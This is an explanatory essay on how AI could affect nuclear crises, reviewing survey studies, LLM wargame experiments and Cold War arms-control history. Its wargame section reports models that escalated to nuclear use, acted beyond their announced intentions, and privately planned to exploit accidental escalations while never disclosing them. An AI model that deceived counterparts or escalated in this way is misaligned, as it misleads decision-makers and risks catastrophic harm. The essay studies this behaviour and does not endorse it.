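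The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public, about 400 for each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Its wording left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both explicit versions in random order, with the second study's wording.

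| Effect of automation, compared with a human-controlled nuclear threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
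| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

The results are not fully consistent. The public found the automated threat more believable in both studies, but the threat clearly reduced their willingness to fight only in the first. MPs found it no more believable but still became less willing to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because they could not bargain with a computer, or may have had a better excuse for backing down because the machine was unprecedented.

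The finding on MPs is fairly fragile. Nine percentage points in a group of 117 is a net change of about ten people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, and a real government might not know that.

Mentioning nuclear weapons had more consistent effects than automation did. In the first study, the share of people who thought a nuclear attack likely rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending. Automation might therefore give a leader some bargaining power, but probably not much over politicians. The leader would also have to rely on early-warning software not to mistake an airliner for a strike aircraft.

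### Pressure to field systems before testing them

Militaries that fear falling behind can also put machines into service too early. Haste has caused deaths even without a close race against a rival. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. In April 2000 an Osprey entered this state and crashed, killing 19.

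*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the Osprey aircraft to show how militaries accept risks to get a capability they want. They can do this even when their bureaucracy is slow. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. AI needs more testing than most equipment because it can fail in unfamiliar ways. In the patrol-boat case, State A might have skipped its trials in fog or against small boats because it had heard that State B was about to field a similar vessel.

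Scharre does not consider this an arms race in the strict sense. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast because of their competition. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Military AI has grown a great deal since then, so that figure is too old to show whether there is an arms race in 2026.

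Scharre argues that military competition in AI is dangerous even if spending on it does not meet the definition of an arms race. In this security dilemma, each side automates more to keep up with the other, and both may end up with faster wars and less control over them. Officials who believe they are in a race may also cut testing, so he advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race".

A payoff table from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helps explain why such talk matters. It concerns the race to build human-level AI, but it also fits early deployment. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back.

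This changes if accidents with untested systems reduce the payoff from rushing by more than 1 point. If its rival holds back, a state then gets less than 3 points by rushing, so it should hold back too. If its rival rushes, it should still rush unless accidents reduce its payoff by more than 2 points. If the loss is between 1 and 2 points, each state does best by copying the other, so a false belief that the rival is rushing is enough to make both rush.

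## How AI advice affects leaders in a crisis

Leaders learn what a rival is doing mostly from their staff, who increasingly rely on software. Some commanders also consult chatbots themselves. The top US general in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly asks ChatGPT about command decisions (Keating 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Vox). Even if, as AI Frontiers expects, no government lets a machine launch nuclear weapons, AI may still shape what a president believes when deciding whether to launch them.

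### How a recommendation reaches a leader

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at the US military headquarters for Europe who gives a language model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Errors can enter at every step before the commander sees a short list of options.

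The data may be out of date, as the records on the Minab school were. It may also be false. When India and Pakistan fought in 2025, misinformation flooded social media in both countries and, according to Keating, pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions.

The model then turns the data into a summary and a set of options. It may invent facts or leave some out, and it cannot detect what its input lacks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that AI errors today are often plausible but false statements, so an officer may not notice them.

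An option that makes military sense can still be dangerous. Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear proliferation at the Middlebury Institute, gave Keating an example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. Planning software then picks a submarine just off the Chinese coast to strike instead. China might then have seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the attack is nuclear.

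Staff officers choose which options to present, and they may leave out the software's warnings about uncertainty to keep the briefing short. Commanders also decide how much uncertainty to accept. Israel used a system called Lavender to find suspected Hamas fighters in Gaza, and according to early reports, officers had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept.

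By the time a recommendation reaches a president, people may have forgotten which parts came from a machine. Suppose the data, the model's summary and the staff's selection are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three will be right only 73 per cent of the time, but the president may hear only that the software is 90 per cent accurate. A second opinion may not help. If the intelligence and operations staffs put the same data into the same model, they will probably get the same mistake, and the president may take their agreement as confirmation.

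The wording of a request also affects the advice. In the patrol-boat case, an officer in State B might ask a model for "options to respond to the attack". The model would then assume that there was an attack, but B's president still needs to find out whether there was one.

### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst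 and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Answers also depended on how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

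A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may well belong to the group that trusts it too much. But the experiment tested a task that fairly junior personnel do, and whether an aircraft is friendly is a question with a correct answer. A president choosing between a diplomatic protest and an airstrike has no such fact to check the advice against.

Training may help. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The evidence is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and the task typically took them 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. The survey respondents had also answered about two years earlier, when fewer people had used chatbots, which may explain part of the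 difference.

More accurate software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system give 500 good answers has little reason to check the next one, even if it concerns a nuclear attack.

### Early experiments with simulated leaders

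Other researchers have let language models make the decisions without a human. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in a design that Elbaum and Panter later reused. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, none had calmed the situation by the end, and some escalated suddenly to nuclear use.

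The model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario over Taiwan, in which a new American autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

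A third group, Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Elbaum and Panter report that some models escalated far more than others, and that they were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Developers have since replaced all these models several times, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed experiment in which GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Newer models have since overtaken these three as well. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

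Payne based the two countries loosely on the early Cold War. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. Beta had a much larger army but only 347 warheads. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides acted at the same time.

The models could choose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from an "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965:

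| Type of action | Number of options | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concession or withdrawal | 8 | From a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender |
| Return to the positions held before the crisis | 1 | – |
| Diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure | 11 | From a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | From saying that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to one tactical strike on a military target |
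| Nuclear campaign | 4 | From a strike on a base in the rival's homeland to a final warning before an all-out attack |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the rival's capital and population centres |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets in a limited area, while strategic weapons threaten the enemy's homeland and cities. Each option had a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the options' descriptions.

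Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows in how many of the 14 it reached each level:

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Score of a tactical nuclear strike or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

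Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), which is probably a little too high. The figure covers every action that scored at least as much as a tactical strike, and two of those actions are threats in which no weapon explodes. Models made such threats three times when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon, so as few as 17 games (81 per cent) may have included a nuclear strike.

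Nuclear attacks in the games rarely made the other side back down. In 28 cases, a model took an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike and the game continued for at least one more turn. The opponent de-escalated in only four of those cases.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes de-escalated by using less force, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their decisions.

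GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a game had a deadline. In nine open-ended games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. In one of those eight, its reasoning on the last turn described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat".

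However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of which also described the players' country or government as facing destruction. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of that threat.

### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model took a nuclear-level action, even a verbal threat, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The program notified that model of the change but showed its opponent only the more extreme action.

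Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. Of these, 34 affected the side Payne had cast as the aggressor, which took more nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its actions to that level. In one game it had issued a final warning, the step just below all-out nuclear war. In the other it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

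No model told its opponent that an escalation was accidental, although the program had prompted it to consider doing so. In their private reasoning, some planned to exploit these accidents. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to secure territory. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

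The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that its rival had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Jervis described a very similar habit in governments.

The opponents had some reason for suspicion, because models often did more than they had announced. Payne's figures imply that they went far beyond their announcements in about 105 of roughly 650 decisions. His count appears to include accidents, since one of his examples is an accident by GPT-5.2. If it includes all 46 accidents, about 44 per cent of these cases were unintended, and an opponent who assumed intent would have been right only slightly more often than wrong.

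If real advisory software behaved like this in the patrol-boat case, State A's software would recommend saying nothing about the malfunction, and State B's would report that State A had meant to shoot.

### Whether the models or the games cause the escalation

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected to find the same aggression but at first did not. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

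This suggests that the goal in the instructions may matter more than any built-in aggression. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Players in their games could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

Payne's rules favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession was therefore likely to lose territory, which makes it less surprising that no model offered one. Threats to attack cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. A state that launched an all-out nuclear attack could win, provided its rival did not do the same on that turn.

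The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Claude's first responses were sceptical, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war the action was meant to prevent. Petrov had similar doubts about his warning system in 1983. In a different game with the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.

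A related criticism is that Payne's Cold War setting may have influenced the models' behaviour. He replies that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. Each model also behaved much the same when it changed sides. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These results are good evidence that the choice of model matters, but they don't show how much any of the models would escalate under rules that rewarded a settlement.

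Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, suspect that AI models' training data makes them less likely to de-escalate. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they argue that models learn about nuclear strategy from a literature that is mostly about threats and resolve and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

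Training may also make models more restrained. Payne thinks training on human feedback could explain why GPT-5.2 was so cautious when it had no deadline. That would fit Rivera's finding that the one model without such training escalated most. Payne cannot prove his explanation because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

League and Dawson propose a way to test some of these explanations with fairly few resources. Researchers would run one fixed version of a model through a single scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it chose its moves from a menu or wrote its own, and whether it received a goal or set its own. Repetition alone would not be enough, because every copy of a model has the same biases. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

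### Whether better instructions reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They used only the neutral starting scenario, without an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each version ten times. Actions scored from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

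One change was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
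| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The model took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs with its original instructions, and none when Elbaum and Panter asked it to think about de-escalation before acting. Tension still rose during the 14 days, but the tension score on the last day was about 40 per cent lower than without that request.

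Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower claim that a user who wants restraint can get more of it from this model in a calm scenario. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the more restrained advice may have been worse in other ways. GPT-5.2 was also restrained until it faced a deadline, and nobody has shown that a short instruction would keep a model restrained under that kind of pressure.

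If fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, other words could probably raise it, and an officer in a hurry might write them without realizing their effect.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

All these models played leaders whose decisions took effect at once, whereas a real adviser, human or machine, advises a leader who can reject the advice. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

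The models' forecasts are probably closer to real advice than their actions are. Before each move, they predicted what the opponent would do, and Payne compared the predictions with what happened. Claude's predictions came close 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. The rare large errors would matter more to a president. GPT-5.2 badly underestimated its opponent's next step in 11 per cent of its forecasts, Gemini in 8 per cent and Claude in 6 per cent. In one game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat, and the opponent attacked.

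A defence ministry can use such tests to check, before relying on a model, whether it becomes more aggressive under a deadline or reads silence as hostility. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends them to proliferation and arms control. The tests can also generate possibilities that human planners might miss. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that refusing to use AI for this analysis would also be risky, because planners would have fewer examples to rely on.

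But the simulations cannot show how likely a real crisis is to end in nuclear war. No war between nuclear powers has ended that way, so researchers have nothing to check the simulations against. The experiments also don't test whether a person accepts the advice, which is the step that matters most. The automation-bias studies measure acceptance, but only for aircraft. If every president would reject a model's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike, that recommendation may do much less harm than a slight overstatement of the chance of an attack, which a president might believe.

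### Human players in a Taiwan crisis

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, has spent several years running wargames in which people decide how to use military AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the games, also worked on the 2024 studies by Rivera and Lamparth. Keating reports that when Schneider has had popular chatbots play her games, they have escalated much as Payne's models did.

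Keating took part in one of the human games in Washington in autumn 2025, with China specialists and policy staff from both American parties. His group played senior Chinese military leaders advising President Xi Jinping. In the scenario, the United States announced a package of missiles for Taiwan, China responded with large exercises, and an American aircraft carrier arrived with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese maritime militia then fired on an American helicopter but hurt nobody.

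With so many ships and aircraft in the area, the Chinese naval commander asked to switch on a new AI system. It could coordinate the defences of every ship, tell friend from foe and fire in response to threats. It had never been used in combat and was 95 per cent accurate in tests. If that meant one mistake in every 20 identifications, a system tracking 60 ships would mislabel about three of them.

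After a tense discussion, the players switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some people aboard. American politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Washington moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

Every group in the game kept the requirement for human approval as the crisis grew worse, despite assurances that the system was reliable. This supports the view that people are reluctant to give machines control over killing, though the players were not real commanders and faced no real attack. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such systems would fail. It does show a weakness in the players' precaution, because the setting that requires human approval is part of a machine that can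 fail. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that human control means, at a minimum, that a system does not exceed the authority it was given.

On a podcast by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Keating later asked how useful a human in the loop is if all of that person's information comes from AI. When the system opened fire, the organisers told the Hoover players that it had malfunctioned, but real leaders might have to find that out from the system itself.

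## How past crises helped and hindered agreements between rivals

Some crises have led rivals to agree on rules, but other severe shocks have led to no agreement, and governments have also banned weapons that nobody had yet used. People often cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the most dangerous nuclear crisis so far, as evidence that rivals need a scare before they accept rules. Washington and Moscow had no quick way to contact each other during the crisis, and they agreed to set up a direct link eight months later. A president who hears that a rival's machine has opened fire would also need a quick way to ask the rival what happened.

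### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

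During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated mostly by letter, which was slow. American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio to save time.

Both governments had proposed a better link before the crisis. According to the official American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline, the United States put "rapid and reliable communications" between leaders into a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962. The Soviet Union added a similar idea to its own draft in July but would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament plan. In December, six weeks after the crisis, the United States suggested that governments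 could adopt such measures one at a time. The two countries signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the timing "no coincidence", which seems right. Both sides now wanted the hotline enough to separate it from a much larger package of measures, though neither had got the idea from the crisis.

The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Each side wrote in its own language and had to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The United States used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

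### The test ban that earlier crises had delayed

The missile crisis is a weaker explanation for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) shows that the three countries had been negotiating since October 1958 and that two earlier crises had set the talks back.

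By the spring of 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on much of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. At a summit in Paris that May, they hoped to settle how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. But the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed before they could settle either issue. In September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of almost three years. The United States did the same within weeks.

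After the missile crisis, both sides wanted progress but still disagreed about inspections. American officials thought eight to ten a year on Soviet territory would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The solution was to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, and to keep allowing underground tests. The United States had suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused until late spring 1963, more than six months after the Cuban missile crisis. Secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June then helped restart the talks.

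Governments had other reasons to want a test ban. An American nuclear test in 1954 had dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and a textbook quoted by the Nuclear Museum calls the ban "a direct response" to public and scientific concern about such damage. Kennedy also hoped to slow China's nuclear programme, and his negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues more generally that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their shared dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals at the same time, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

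The missile crisis probably still helped. According to a summary of his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, traced the growth of trust between the two leaders to the crisis's peaceful end. But the test ban treaty was much narrower than the complete ban the negotiators had wanted. The superpowers moved their tests underground and made them routine, while France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

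### Collisions at sea and the 1972 agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed and blocked each other, and sometimes collided. On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker was keeping a Soviet destroyer away from an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan when the two destroyers collided. The next day the Walker collided with another Soviet destroyer. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but each government blamed the other. Gerald Ford, then a leading Republican in Congress, suggested giving American captains guidance that included using their weapons.

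In March 1968 the United States proposed talks on safety at sea, but the Soviet Union did not accept for more than two and a half years. On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer crossed in front of the British carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean to disrupt the carrier's flights. The carrier hit it, and two Soviet sailors died. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) reports that the Soviet government answered the American proposal the following day. Governments rarely change policy that quickly, so the deaths may have hastened a decision that Soviet officials were already considering.

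A political deadline also helped. When President Nixon announced that he would visit Moscow in May 1972, an American negotiator remarked that "leaders want to sign agreements at summits", according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May, five years after the Walker collisions.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching the other side. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. They must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or weapons. In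 1973 the two countries extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

When a captain believes the other side has broken a rule, his navy records the event and can complain through the naval attaché at the other country's embassy. Delegations led by naval officers then discuss the year's incidents at an annual meeting, away from the press. American officials had a stamp that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one meeting, a Soviet admiral admitted a pilot's violation of the agreement, which he would probably have denied in public, and said the pilot would be punished.

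The arrangement survived serious political crises. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how, in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States alleged eight violations around one of its ships, the Harlan County, most of them within a single week. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets might then accuse the United States of breaching the agreement, and that the meeting was the right place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow but refused the more lavish entertainment, though their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

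The meetings also changed what the navies did. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, it stopped. The Americans had likewise changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Naval incidents did not stop altogether after 1972. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents after that year between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to a review by Bogart (2018). The evidence also comes largely from one side. McKinney's main criticism in another review of the book, *Incidents at Sea* (2019), is that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so readers cannot tell whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were following the rules.

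The agreement covers only the high seas, so it did not prevent clashes in coastal waters, where the two countries disagreed about rights of passage. In 1988 the United States sent two warships through waters just off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. At that summer's annual meeting, the American admiral agreed with his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative. The following year the Soviet Union recognised the right of passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right.

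Russia and the United States kept the agreement after the Cold War, and the U.S. Navy has described the annual talks as an "enduring commitment" to reducing risk. But the two countries suspended a separate high-level military channel in autumn 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They did not agree to restore it until February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

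### Weapons banned before anyone used them

Governments agreed to some bans before the banned weapons had hurt anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside a coastal zone. In 1995 governments adopted a ban on lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

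These governments had some warning. In July 1962 the United States had exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging several satellites. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, so such weapons already existed, even if no army had used them widely. But none of the three bans required a confrontation in which leaders feared immediate war.

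A common objection is that the bans held because the weapons were not worth having, which is largely true of nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to repair. Unlike a missile submarine, a missile on the seabed cannot move away once an enemy finds it. The superpowers kept the weapons that did these jobs better.

The Soviet Union also found a way around the space ban. It built a missile that put its warhead into orbit and brought it down before it had circled the Earth. The United States decided that this did not break the treaty, and the Soviet Union deployed the missile.

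The ban on blinding lasers is similarly narrow. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) notes that armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and have much the same effect in battle. It adds that the ban has lasted even though nobody has clearly explained why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him.

Some agreements have succeeded even though they restricted militarily useful weapons. Even the threat of chemical weapons, for example, forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Most states still refrain from using these weapons because they consider the suffering excessive and expect an enemy to reply in kind.

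Governments that write rules early may also misjudge how people will use the technology. Before the First World War, they banned gas released from projectiles, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters, was technically legal. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), give submarines as another example. The law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships, and the restraint did not last.

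### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not produce an agreement, which suggests that a greater shock does not make one more likely. Less than a year later, on 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US proposal for the United Nations to control nuclear resources. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* calls the offer "unprecedented and noble".

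Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all countries. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after this system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out controls. Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

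The United States and the Soviet Union both understood the danger of nuclear war. They failed to agree on control of nuclear weapons because the weapons were extremely valuable, only the United States had them, and any reliable check would have opened the Soviet Union to foreign inspectors. The hotline didn't require either government to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

### The 2001 collision and the 2023 balloon

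In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, borrowing many provisions from the 1972 agreement. Their agreement was in place on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan without permission. China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

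Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes the 1998 arrangement as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking" and says it neither prevented nor resolved the collision. It took the two countries until November 2014, more than 13 years after the collision, to agree detailed rules for encounters between ships. They added rules for aircraft the following year.

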